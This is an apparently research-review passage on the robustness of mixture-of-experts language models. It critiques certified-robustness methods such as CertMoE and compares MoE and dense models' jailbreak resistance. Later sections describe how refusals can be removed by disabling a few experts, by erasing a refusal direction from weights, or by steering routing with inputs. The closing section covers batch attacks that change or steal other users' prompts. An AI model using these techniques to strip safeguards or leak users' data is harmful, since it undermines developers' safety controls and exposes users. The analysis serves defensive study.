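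The ordinary half of the dual model needs no such repair, because the theorem allows its probabilities to change in any way. A developer could combine a sparse ordinary model with a dense robust one and keep the full guarantee if the dense model's Lipschitz constant is known and small enough. The robust half could also be a classifier that averages its predictions over random Gaussian noise. Bai and colleagues give the ℓ₂ Lipschitz constant of such a classifier as √(2/(πσ²)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This constant is finite even if the underlying network jumps.

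## Does randomized smoothing give valid guarantees for these models?

Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantees hold for any classifier, so they can be as valid for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model as for a dense one. But they cover only the vote, not the model's ordinary answer, and they require random changes large enough to hide most of what the attacker changed. The certificates in *CertMoE*, which was designed for MoE language models, don't meet that requirement.

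### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class c with the highest probability

P(f(x + ε) = c),

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p be the probability of the leading class and q that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every perturbation whose ℓ₂ length is below

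R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. With two classes, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p). If σ = 0.25, a class with 90% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.32, and one with 99% has a radius of 0.58.

The proof is based on the worst case among all classifiers that give the leading class a share p of the votes at x, which is the classifier where that class loses the most votes when an attacker moves the input by δ. With two classes, this classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. The leading class still gets a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of its votes, which is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ < R.

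This argument does not require f to be continuous. Suppose a flat routing boundary lies 0.05 from the input, and the experts on the far side always give the wrong label. With σ = 0.05, 84% of noisy copies stay on the near side, and the formula gives a radius of 0.05, exactly the distance to the boundary. If the experts on the far side gave the correct label, copies that crossed would still be labeled correctly, and the boundary would not reduce the radius. Only switches that change the label affect the smoothed guarantee, whereas the deterministic certificates in the previous section had to allow for every possible switch.

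Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for "any deterministic or random function". An MoE model with fixed weights is a single function of its input, even though it uses different experts for different inputs, so the theorem applies to it. But if a server enforces expert capacity limits, an attacker who controls other texts in the batch can change the function itself, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

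Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the certifier samples noisy copies and uses a statistical lower bound on p. For a dense ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certifying each image used 100,000 copies and took 110 seconds, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier had 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 2.0, the best version had 19% certified and 57% clean accuracy.

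### Hiding words instead of adding noise

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text, because an attacker replaces whole words. Levine and Feizi (2019) solved the same problem for images, where an attacker changes a few pixels completely, by hiding a random selection of pixels in each copy of the image (*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*). Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted this method to words and called the result RanMASK (*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*).

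Suppose a text has n words, each copy shows k of them, and an attacker replaces d words. A copy that hides all d replaced words is the same before and after the attack, so its vote can't change. The share of copies that show at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. No class can gain or lose more than this share of the votes. The label is therefore safe if the leading class's share p satisfies p − Δ > 0.5, or if its lead over every other class is greater than 2Δ.

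When the attacker changes one word, Δ is k/n, the share of words left visible in each copy. The method therefore has to hide more than half the words to certify even a single change. The table applies the formula to a text of 20 words.

| Words hidden | Copies that show a given changed word | Most changes that a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 12 | 40% | 1 |
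| 16 | 20% | 2 |
| 18 | 10% | 5 |

### How CertMoE takes routing into account

Wang and colleagues argue in *CertMoE* that existing certificates are unreliable for MoE language models because they assume a fixed path of computation. When the researchers perturbed the text of film reviews, more than half of the tokens in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B switched to a different set of experts. In another Qwen model, rounding differences changed only about 10% of routing decisions. However, the *CertMoE* figure counts a token as switched even if only one of its experts is different, so it doesn't measure how much the output changed.

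CertMoE works in four steps:

1. It hides random words in many copies of the text. For each copy and layer, it counts how many tokens choose each expert and notes the k most popular experts. An expert's routing score is the share of copies in which it is among them.
2. It puts the experts with the highest routing scores into a pool larger than k. It then certifies that the k leading experts will stay inside this pool if an attacker changes up to a certain number of words.
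3. It restricts the router to the pool and certifies a majority vote by this restricted network.
4. It takes the smallest radius from all the layers and the vote, and adds up their failure probabilities.

The pool allows some routing changes. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B runs 4 of 60 experts per token in each of its 24 layers, and no texts could be certified when the leading experts had to stay exactly the same. With 12 experts in each pool, CertMoE certified 64 of 100 texts.

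Step 2 requires the lowest routing score among the k leading experts to exceed the highest score outside the pool by more than 2βΔ. Step 3 requires the leading class to be ahead by more than 2γΔ. Both β and γ are probabilities, and values below 1 make these conditions easier to meet than Levine and Feizi's condition, which is the case where both are 1.

### Results on three language models

The researchers tested each certificate with three standard attacks that replaced or misspelled words, changing no more words than the certificate allowed. A certificate counted as violated if any attack changed the certified label. The table gives results for 100 test texts from SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews that the model labels as positive or negative.

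| Model | Certified, RanMASK | Violated | Certified, with CertMoE | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 94 texts | 32.98% | 64 texts | 6.25% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89 texts | 39.33% | 44 texts | 9.09% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE-Instruct | 94 texts | 36.17% | 38 texts | 0% |

The samples are small. CertMoE's violation rates are based on 4 violations in 64 texts, 4 in 44 and 0 in 38. The true rate for the last group could plausibly be as high as 7.6%. The attacks also try only some of the permitted changes, so all the rates in the table are lower limits.

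The researchers also used a second baseline, SelfDenoise, which was introduced in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) for models not trained on masked text. It uses a language model to fill in the hidden words in each copy before classifying it. On SST-2, adding CertMoE reduced SelfDenoise's violations from 36–39% to 0–12%, but the number of certified texts fell from 86–96 to 22–42.

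CertMoE helped less on AGNews, a dataset of news items in four topics. With RanMASK, it cut the violation rate from 10.1% to 6.4% for the Qwen model and from 30.1% to 6.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With SelfDenoise, it cut Qwen's rate only from 17.9% to 17.3%. For Phi, plain RanMASK, which doesn't account for routing, had a violation rate of only 7.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a news topic is harder to change with a few words than the sentiment of a review. If so, the violation rate depends heavily on the task and doesn't directly measure the damage done by routing.

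### Why these certificates can't be valid

The main experiments hid only 20% of the words, both for the routing and for the vote, so an attacker who changes one word changes about 80% of the copies. (Rounding lowers this share for some short texts, but never below half.) The black-box condition would require the leading class to be ahead by more than 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, but no class can lead by more than 1. The same limit applies to the routing scores.

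A dense model would have the same problem. The certifier tests only copies of the original text, and after the attack, 80% of the copies contain a word it has never tested. Without further assumptions about the classifier, the votes on all of those copies could change. One of the paper's further experiments hides 40% of the words for the vote, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a given changed word would still appear in 60% of the copies.

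All the certificates in these experiments therefore depend on the constants that relax the condition. RanMASK defines β as the share of votes for the leading class among those copies of the original text that show at least one of the words the attacker will change. Its condition is

p − βΔ > 0.5.

With the exact β, this refinement is valid because an attacker can't take away votes that the class never had. But the left-hand side then equals the share of all copies that both vote for the class and hide every changed word. If only 20% of the copies hide a given word, the left-hand side is at most 0.2, which is too low to certify a change to that word even with a perfect estimate of β.

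In practice, β is also hard to know because it depends on which words the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues used p instead because β averaged close to p over randomly chosen words, but an attacker doesn't choose words at random.

For example, suppose RanMASK hides 12 words in each copy of a 20-word review. The classifier is right on every copy where the word "love" is visible and on 75% of the copies where it is hidden. The correct class then has p = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. With β = 0.85, the left-hand side is 0.51, so RanMASK would certify one change. But if replacing "love" makes the classifier wrong on every copy where the new word is visible, the correct class gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of the votes and loses. Using the exact β for this word, which is 1, would have prevented the false certificate.

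Zeng and colleagues report a median certified radius of one word on SST-2 for a dense RoBERTa model with 20% of the words hidden. Even the estimate β = p doesn't explain how the method can certify any change at that setting, since p − 0.8p is also at most 0.2. Their published algorithm may explain the result. It starts with zero changed words, adds one each time the condition holds, and returns the first number for which the condition fails, so a text that passes only the test for zero changes gets a radius of one.

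Zhang and colleagues refer readers to the same algorithm for SelfDenoise. If the baselines in *CertMoE* also use it, a certificate for one word shows little more than that the vote on the clean text was correct and reasonably clear. This would explain why the baselines certified around 90% of SST-2 texts. It would also explain the violations, since many correctly classified reviews depend on one or two words. One attack on the Qwen model broke a RanMASK certificate by changing "is this progress?" to "is this breakthrough?"

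CertMoE follows RanMASK in estimating its constants from the sampled votes. If it sets γ to the leading class's share p, its condition requires a lead of more than 1.6p, which is impossible because the lead can't exceed p. The positive radii it reports must therefore come from a smaller estimate of γ or from the same counting error.

### What reduced the violations?

CertMoE did pick out texts that were harder to attack. For the Qwen model, it kept 64 of RanMASK's 94 certified texts, with 4 violations among them. We would expect about 21 if the 64 had been chosen at random. But a simpler filter, such as keeping the 64 texts with the clearest votes, might have done as well. The paper doesn't compare CertMoE with such a filter, so we can't tell how much the routing check contributed.

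The theorem is supposed to hold for any pool size, so the researchers tested it further by varying the size for the Qwen model on SST-2.

| Experts in each pool, of 60 | Texts certified | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64 | 6.25% |
| 24 | 69 | 44.93% |
| 36 | 84 | 48.19% |
| 48 | 93 | 40.86% |

With 24 or more experts in the pool, the violation rate was higher than the 33% that RanMASK had without any routing check. The researchers had set the total failure probability at 10%, so rates above 40% are strong evidence that the guarantee doesn't hold. They see pool size as a trade-off between certifying more texts and certifying them reliably, and choose it on separate validation texts. A valid certificate should not need this tuning, though it is reasonable for a heuristic.

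Increasing the pool from 12 to 24 experts added only five certified texts, but violations rose from 4 to 31. If the two sets of texts were mostly the same, harder texts can't explain the increase. The larger pool may have produced larger certified radii, which would have let the attacks change more words. Increasing the pool also changes the restricted network whose predictions are counted as votes.

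Testing a dense model in the same way would help separate the effect of routing from these other problems. *CertMoE* doesn't include such a test, but the SelfDenoise experiments provide a rough substitute. They applied RanMASK to Alpaca, a dense language model, and attacked it by changing up to 10% of the words. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 84.0% to 52.5% under one attack and 48.0% under another, a loss of about 40% of the correct answers. The attack limits were different, so we can't compare this figure directly with the violation rates, but it shows that hiding words and voting can fail badly on dense models too.

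### From the vote to the original model

If CertMoE had hidden enough words and used valid constants, it would guarantee the majority vote of the restricted network. The paper also concludes that the original model keeps its label, on the grounds that the two networks compute the same thing when the routing stays inside the pools.

A correct vote over masked copies of a text doesn't imply that the original model's answer on the full text is correct, even if the same network produces both. If each copy hides 90% of the words, a given changed word is hidden in 90% of the copies, so the vote may be unaffected. The original model processes the whole text once, so its input always includes the changed word, which may mislead it.

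The restricted network may also differ from the full network. CertMoE certifies the most popular experts for the text as a whole, but the full network's router can still send individual tokens to experts outside that pool. In one layer of the Qwen model, the router makes 80 choices among 60 experts for a text of 20 tokens. An expert that only one token uses may well be missing from a pool of 12. The restricted network then has to send that token to a different expert, which may change the network's output even without an attack.

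The violation tests can't detect either problem, because they attack only the smoothed classifier that each method certifies. A violation rate of 0% for Phi therefore doesn't measure how often the original model's ordinary answers would change.

A router can have a valid smoothing certificate if the deployed system uses the smoothed router. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use one majority vote to choose a noise level for each image and a second vote at that level to classify it. They also show that the first vote can choose between complete expert classifiers. As in CertMoE, the certified radius is the smaller of the two stages' radii, and the failure probabilities add up. But here the deployed system uses both votes, so the guarantee covers its answer. The first vote adds about 60% to the computation that ordinary smoothing needs at inference. The method routes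 each image once, whereas a language model routes every token in every layer.

A complete MoE model is simpler to certify without certifying its router separately. A vote over the whole model's answers already includes the effects of every routing change, and the black-box theorem applies directly.

### What a sound certificate costs

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) delete random words instead of masking them, which lets them certify against inserted and deleted words as well as replaced ones. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the deletion method and proves that it gives a tighter guarantee against replaced words than masking does, for the same vote and the same share of words deleted or masked.

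The base model was a dense RoBERTa that the researchers fine-tuned on texts with words deleted. The table gives clean accuracy and the median certified radius, in changed words, for IMDB film reviews and emails from a spam dataset. Both kinds of text average about 230 words.

| Words deleted | IMDB accuracy | IMDB radius | Spam accuracy | Spam radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no vote | 93.5% | None | 98.0% | None |
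| 50% | 94.3% | 0 | 98.2% | 0 |
| 60% | 93.2% | 1 | 98.5% | 1 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1 | 97.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 88.3% | 2 | 97.8% | 6 |
| 95% | 85.6% | 3 | 97.8% | 10 |
| 99% | 68.0% | 6 | 84.2% | 25 |

The radius is zero when 50% of the words are deleted, as the black-box calculation predicts. At higher deletion rates, the loss of accuracy depends on the task. Spam emails contain many clues, so the classifier stays almost as accurate with 95% of the words deleted, but the sentiment of a review may depend on a single adjective.

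The short reviews in SST-2 are harder still. Zeng and colleagues' RoBERTa model classified 92.4% of them correctly with 20% of the words masked, 83.3% with 70% masked and 81.4% with 80% masked. With 90% masked, it did no better than chance. A valid certificate on SST-2, CertMoE's main dataset, would therefore probably lower accuracy by about ten points, even with a model trained on masked text. A large language model without such training could lose more.

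Randomized smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 copies of each text, 1,000 to predict the label and 4,000 to certify it. CertMoE used only 100 copies to predict and 500 to certify, but its routing check roughly doubled the running time. Certifying a smoothed MoE model as a black box would avoid that check but require hiding many more words.

Wang and colleagues describe CertMoE as a tool to use on demand while the model otherwise runs as usual, but the usual single-pass answers have no guarantee. To guarantee every answer, developers have to use a vote over noisy copies of the input for each request, even if they compute certificates only occasionally. This multiplies the computation by the number of copies. A vote over few copies may also be too close to call. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies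 and on 1% with 10,000, and they note that an attacker could force it to abstain more often.

Because the compute needed for each vote depends on the active parameters, smoothing an MoE model takes about as much compute as smoothing a compute-matched dense model, and far less than smoothing a dense model with the same total parameters. The MoE model would also have larger certified radii if it classified altered copies more consistently than the dense model. The earlier finding that random noise hurt some MoE models less than dense ones is weak evidence that it might. To test this directly, researchers could train an MoE model and its dense baselines on the same heavily masked texts and compare their certified accuracy with β set to 1.

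## Are language models with experts easier to attack than dense ones?

Nobody has shown that language models with experts are easier to attack than dense ones. On altered or unusually hard text, MoE models have made slightly fewer mistakes than dense models with about as many active parameters. Comparisons of how well chat models keep refusing harmful requests contradict each other, and none of them separates the effect of the experts from that of safety training.

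Attacks can cause two different failures in language models. A classifier that mislabels a film review after someone swaps two words makes the same sort of error as an image classifier under attack. A chat model can also fail by complying with a harmful request that its developers trained it to decline, and a prompt that gets it to do so is called a jailbreak. The model may fully understand such a prompt, so its accuracy on difficult text is a poor measure of how firmly it refuses.

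### Wrong answers on difficult text

The fullest comparison of accuracy dates from 2024 and covers small models. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-RBench*, fine-tuned MoE models and dense baselines on the same tasks. They paired models with similar numbers of active parameters:

- Switch-base-32 runs one of 32 experts per token. Its baseline, T5-base, uses the same compute and the same pre-training data.
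- MoLM-350M-K2 runs two of 32 experts. Its baseline is Pythia-410M, which has similar training data.
- LlamaMoE-3B-K2 runs two of 16 experts. Its baseline is OpenLlama-3B.

One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI is the ordinary test, SNLI-hard leaves out questions that a model can answer from superficial cues, and people wrote the ANLI questions to fool earlier models. For the ANLI test, the training data also included ANLI examples. The other task was to classify film reviews from SST-2, first as written and then in ten altered versions, some in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or a tweet. The table gives the MoE model's lead in accuracy, in percentage points.

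| MoE model and dense baseline | SNLI | SNLI-hard | ANLI | Reviews, original | Reviews, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-base-32, T5-base | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| MoLM-350M-K2, Pythia-410M | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| LlamaMoE-3B-K2, OpenLlama-3B | −0.7 | 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The MoE models' leads are larger on the difficult tests, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' greater total size does not fully explain them. But models make more errors on difficult tests, so the same percentage reduction in errors produces a larger lead. Switch-base-32 made 12% fewer errors than T5-base on SNLI, 11% fewer on SNLI-hard and only 4% fewer on ANLI. For this pair, the best matched of the three, the lead seems to reflect better accuracy in general rather than extra robustness on difficult examples.

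A comparison between models with nearly equal clean accuracy is more favourable to experts. Pythia-1.4B has four times as many active parameters as MoLM-350M-K2, but scored 90.1% on SNLI to the MoE model's 90.4%. The MoE model led by 2.9 points on SNLI-hard. It also led by 0.3 points on the altered reviews, although it was 0.7 points behind on the originals.

The LlamaMoE result is harder to interpret. Its developers made it by splitting the dense LLaMA-2-7B into experts and training it further, so it may beat OpenLlama-3B because it started from a better model. The researchers didn't test LLaMA-2-7B itself, which would have been a natural baseline with equal total parameters.

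Training choices can also reverse the result. The researchers trained MoLM-350M-K2 on one collection of sentence pairs and tested it on three unfamiliar ones. Its average accuracy ranged from 44.2% to 47.3%, depending on the load-balancing penalty, whether the router was trainable, and the rate of expert dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the experts during training. Its baseline, Pythia-410M, scored 46.5%, so the settings determined which model did better. Switch-base-32 stayed ahead of T5-base throughout. Alternating between router and expert updates, the idea behind AdvMoE, did not help and lowered MoLM's accuracy on familiar data from 84.8% to 82.6%.

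The tests were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for inputs that fool these particular models, so the results don't measure the worst an attacker could do. The researchers found that altering the reviews changed MoLM's routing, mostly in the middle layers. They suggest that this flexibility helps the model handle unfamiliar styles. The change in routing might equally be a side effect, and testing the model with its original routing frozen would help distinguish between these explanations.

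### Newer evidence on perturbed text

No similar test seems to compare recent MoE and dense language models from the same family. The certified text classifiers in the previous section don't provide that comparison, since *CertMoE* has no dense control.

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* includes a small experiment that swaps neighbouring words. After two swaps, a dense linear classifier's score on CoLA, a grammar task with a perfect score of 1, fell by 0.23. The scores of four MoE versions fell by between 0.11 and 0.18. On film reviews and news topics, scores for both kinds of classifier fell by less than 0.01. CoLA is the most informative of these tasks because grammar depends on word order much more than sentiment or topic does, but these classifiers are far simpler than a chat model.

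*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports that typing errors reduced accuracy nearly nine times as much for Qwen2-7B-Instruct as for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models are dense, about the same size and from the same developer. Differences in training can therefore affect robustness much more than the use of experts has in any measurement so far.

### GPT and DeepSeek

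A comparison of refusals in GPT and DeepSeek models might seem to test architecture, since DeepSeek is known for its MoE models. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced harmful content. Each range covers one of three groups: the five DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, or GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

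| Type of attack | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 34–42 | 22–34 | 10–21 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 31–42 | 3–25 | 3–12 |
| Suffixes optimised on other models | 33–39 | 39–43 | 22–23 |
| Words disguised as text pictures | 27–45 | 33–37 | 22–23 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 28–37 | 36–48 | 22–23 |
| Tree search over rewritten prompts | 37–53 | 48–63 | 56–58 |
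| Persuasion | 16–21 | 11–15 | 12–17 |
| Prompts generated by a model without examples | 33–40 | 24–29 | 13–19 |

GPT-4 was the hardest to attack in most rows, but tree search succeeded more often against it than against DeepSeek. Wu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's weakness on plain requests and similar prompts may come from limited safety training or "suboptimal expert module optimization".

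Experts can't be the cause, because the DeepSeek models in this study are dense. DeepSeek distilled them by training existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the outputs of its large reasoning model. OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the models treated as dense in the comparison may include sparse ones.

The two groups also differ in almost everything else that could matter, including training data and safety training. The DeepSeek models complied with over a third of plain requests without any attack. Size matters too. When the researchers used the DeepSeek models' own gradients to search for attacks, the success rate rose from 33% for the smallest model to 55% for the largest.

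Distillation alone can make a model much easier to attack. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct before and after DeepSeek distilled its own model's reasoning into it, which left the architecture unchanged. An attack that adds misleading reasoning to the end of the prompt succeeded 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% after.

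### MoE and dense models from one family

Li and colleagues tested 32 open models. The three safest were MoE models, but dense Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 models were safer than several larger MoE models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B. The researchers conclude that the effect of the MoE architecture remains unclear.

Their results for Qwen3 allow a closer comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B is an MoE model with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active. The dense Qwen3-32B has about the same total, while the dense Qwen3-8B is closer in active parameters, though it still has more than twice as many. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests that includes jailbroken versions. A response counts as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful.

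| Condition | Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | Qwen3-8B (dense) | Qwen3-32B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched off | 6.5 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Reasoning switched on | 15.4 | 15.6 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning on, misleading text after the prompt | 16.8 | 16.1 | 22.5 |
| Reasoning on, misleading start to the response | 35.0 | 36.5 | 39.1 |

The MoE model did about as well as the 8B model and better than the 32B model. We shouldn't attribute this to the experts, because later training changed the results far more. A reasoning-specialised version of the same MoE model, which Qwen released in July 2025, gave unsafe responses in 15.2% of cases in the last condition, compared with 35.0% for the original.

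*SAFEx* (2025) reports the opposite result for the same two large Qwen3 models. It measured how often models refused plain harmful requests and jailbroken versions of them. It also repeated the plain requests after disabling a few experts in each MoE model.

| Model | Plain requests refused | Jailbroken requests refused | Experts disabled | Plain requests refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
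| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 93.6% | 45.2% | 12 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 92.6% | 64.8% | | |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B (MoE) | 87.4% | 52.0% | 5 | 65.0% |
| Qwen1.5-32B (dense) | 88.0% | 54.8% | | |
| Mixtral-8x7B (MoE) | 70.8% | 47.0% | 2 | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B (dense) | 69.8% | 48.4% | | |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B (MoE) | 85.2% | 52.4% | 5 | 64.4% |

The researchers conclude that MoE models are significantly more susceptible to jailbreaks, but only the Qwen3 pair shows a large difference. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests they used 500 requests. With 500 requests, chance could produce a gap of about six points between two models that each refuse half of them. The gaps of 2.8 points for Qwen1.5 and 1.4 points for Mixtral are well within that range.

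The dense baselines also differ in size relative to their MoE counterparts. Qwen3-32B has roughly as many total parameters as its counterpart, Qwen1.5-32B has more than twice as many, and Mistral-7B has little more than half of Mixtral's active parameter count.

The two studies may disagree about Qwen3 because they used different jailbreaks and counted different things. A model that answers a harmful request with harmless advice neither refuses nor produces unsafe content. So far, the Qwen3 results don't show whether mixture-of-experts or dense models are easier to attack.

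*MoE-RBench* comes closest to giving MoE and dense models the same safety training. After fine-tuning on about 50,000 general instructions without safety examples, the MoE models gave roughly as many harmful responses as dense models with similar active parameters. Adding 500 examples of refusals reduced harmful responses more in the MoE models than in the dense ones. However, *MoE-RBench* used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and the paired models still differed in pre-training.

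### Do refusals depend on a few experts?

To choose which experts to disable, *SAFEx* recorded which ran most often on plain harmful requests and on jailbroken ones, and kept only those that ranked high in repeated samples of the prompts. It then disabled the experts that were prominent for plain requests but not for jailbroken ones.

*SAFEx* reports that 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B accounted for a 22-point drop in refusals. That is 0.2% of the experts, but their share of the computation is probably larger, because the researchers deliberately chose experts that run often. The model runs eight experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token, so if all 12 ran for every token, they would make up 3% of the experts in use.

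Which experts are disabled clearly matters, because disabling 15 experts selected without the repeated sampling lowered the refusal rate by only seven points. But the model still refused 72% of plain requests without the 12 experts, so most refusals didn't depend on them. A drop in refusals also doesn't prove that the experts were specialised for safety, because disabling busy experts may damage the model more generally.

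Other studies disagree about how the router is involved. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that routing in safety-trained MoE models depends mostly on the topic, and that a model's safety behaviour can change while its routing stays nearly the same. To separate the effects of topic and safety behaviour, it compares routing for the same harmful prompt followed by a refusal and by a compliant answer, and for harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. *SAFEx* compares plain and jailbroken prompts, whose wording differs, so some of the experts it identifies may respond to the wording rather than the harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues still think that a small subset of experts enforces safety. They dispute only that the model refuses by sending harmful requests to different experts.

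How much safety behavior is concentrated in particular experts also varies with the model's design. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports fewer apparent safety experts in Mixtral, which runs two of eight large experts, than in OpenAI's gpt-oss or in OLMoE, which choose from 32 and 64 experts respectively. With only eight experts, each one in Mixtral probably has to handle many kinds of text. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) also found that most of Mixtral's experts serve both harmful and harmless prompts, although suppressing selected experts still affected refusals.

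Training can make a model's safety less dependent on a few experts. *MESA*, a method presented at ICML in 2026, spreads safety behavior over more experts. When researchers disabled the five or ten most safety-critical experts, models trained this way still refused harmful requests more reliably than the original. If that result holds widely, the concentration of safety in a few experts is partly a product of ordinary safety training and not a fixed property of sparse models.

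*RouteHijack* (Xu, Belguith and colleagues, 2026) found that inputs alone can steer routing away from such experts, so even users who can't change the weights can do this.

### The missing dense control

Dense models can also concentrate their refusals. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) describes an established attack that removes refusals from dense models of up to about 70 billion parameters by editing the weights to erase a single direction from the vectors that pass between layers. Many weights share this direction, so the refusals are not confined to a few sub-networks.

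Shi and colleagues applied the attack to GLM-5.3-Flash, an MoE model with 320 billion parameters. Editing only the routed experts removed 15% of refusals, compared with 4% for only the attention and 2% for only the dense layers. Editing all of them together removed 78%, far more than the sum of the separate effects. The experts therefore account for some of this model's refusal behaviour, but not most of it on their own.

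None of these results shows whether sparse models concentrate refusals more than dense ones do. *SAFEx* tested three dense models on jailbroken prompts but did not disable any part of those models. The main results of *RouteHijack* are all for MoE models, and Shi and colleagues compare their results only with earlier work on dense models.

The control would not be difficult to run on Qwen3-32B. Researchers could divide its feed-forward layers into groups of neurons about as large as an expert, select groups by the *SAFEx* procedure, and disable the same share of the computation as in the MoE model. If refusals fell by a similar amount, the vulnerability would come from safety training in general. To rule out general damage, the researchers would also need to disable random groups that are as active as the selected ones, and check both models' answers to harmless questions.

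### What a clean test needs

Isolating the effect of architecture would require at least three models trained from scratch on the same data: an MoE model, a dense model with the same number of active parameters, and a dense model with the same total number. For a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, the dense models would have 3.3 and 30.5 billion parameters. Each model's settings should be tuned separately, and each model should preferably be trained several times, since settings alone changed MoLM's accuracy by three points.

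The models would then need the same safety training. This is straightforward with a fixed set of example answers but harder with reinforcement learning, where each model learns from its own responses. Before any attack, the researchers should check that the models refuse similar shares of harmful requests and seldom refuse harmless ones. Otherwise a model could look robust because it refuses nearly everything.

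A suffix optimised on one dense model may transfer better to other dense models than to an MoE model, which would make the MoE model look safer than it is. Evaluators should therefore develop attacks against each model separately, with the same budget of computation and queries. They should include attacks on the MoE model's routing and search equally hard for the dense models' own weak points. As with AutoAttack, a request should count as safely handled only if every attack on it fails.

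The number of requests also matters. If 500 requests leave a margin of error of about six points, reducing that to three takes about 2,000.

Training three models from scratch is expensive, but LlamaMoE suggests a cheaper design. Researchers could cut a dense model into experts, then give both the result and the original the same additional text and safety training. The two models would share most of their training history and have nearly equal total parameters. However, experts cut from a dense model may specialise less than experts trained from the start, and specialisation is what would make a refusal depend on a few experts.

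## What should a team deploying such a model test and change?

The team should test the whole serving system, because the way a server groups requests and spreads experts across its processors can change or delay an MoE model's answers. In most attacks described so far, the attacker altered the same input that the model got wrong. On a shared server, an attacker can also interfere with other people's requests. The publisher of a downloaded model may also have tampered with it.

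### One user's request can change another's answer

An attacker's prompts can change the model's answer to another prompt in the same batch when the server limits how many tokens each expert accepts. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) demonstrated this on Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two of eight experts per token. They put a prompt asking for 1+1 in a batch with seven attacker-controlled prompts and capped each expert at 38 of the batch's 96 tokens. A random search found attacker prompts that filled one expert, which then skipped a token of the target prompt. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

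This was a proof of concept. Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of only 25.9%, and the attacker could always put the target prompt last. The attack failed when the target came first or when each expert could accept at least half of the batch's tokens. Mixtral as published doesn't limit how many tokens an expert can accept, so it isn't vulnerable to this attack.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used the same kind of dependence to read another user's text and recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages. Each message was a single common English word, and the model was only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed so that each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the batch. The attacker also had the weights and controlled the order of the batch, so the result is weak evidence about the risk to a real service.

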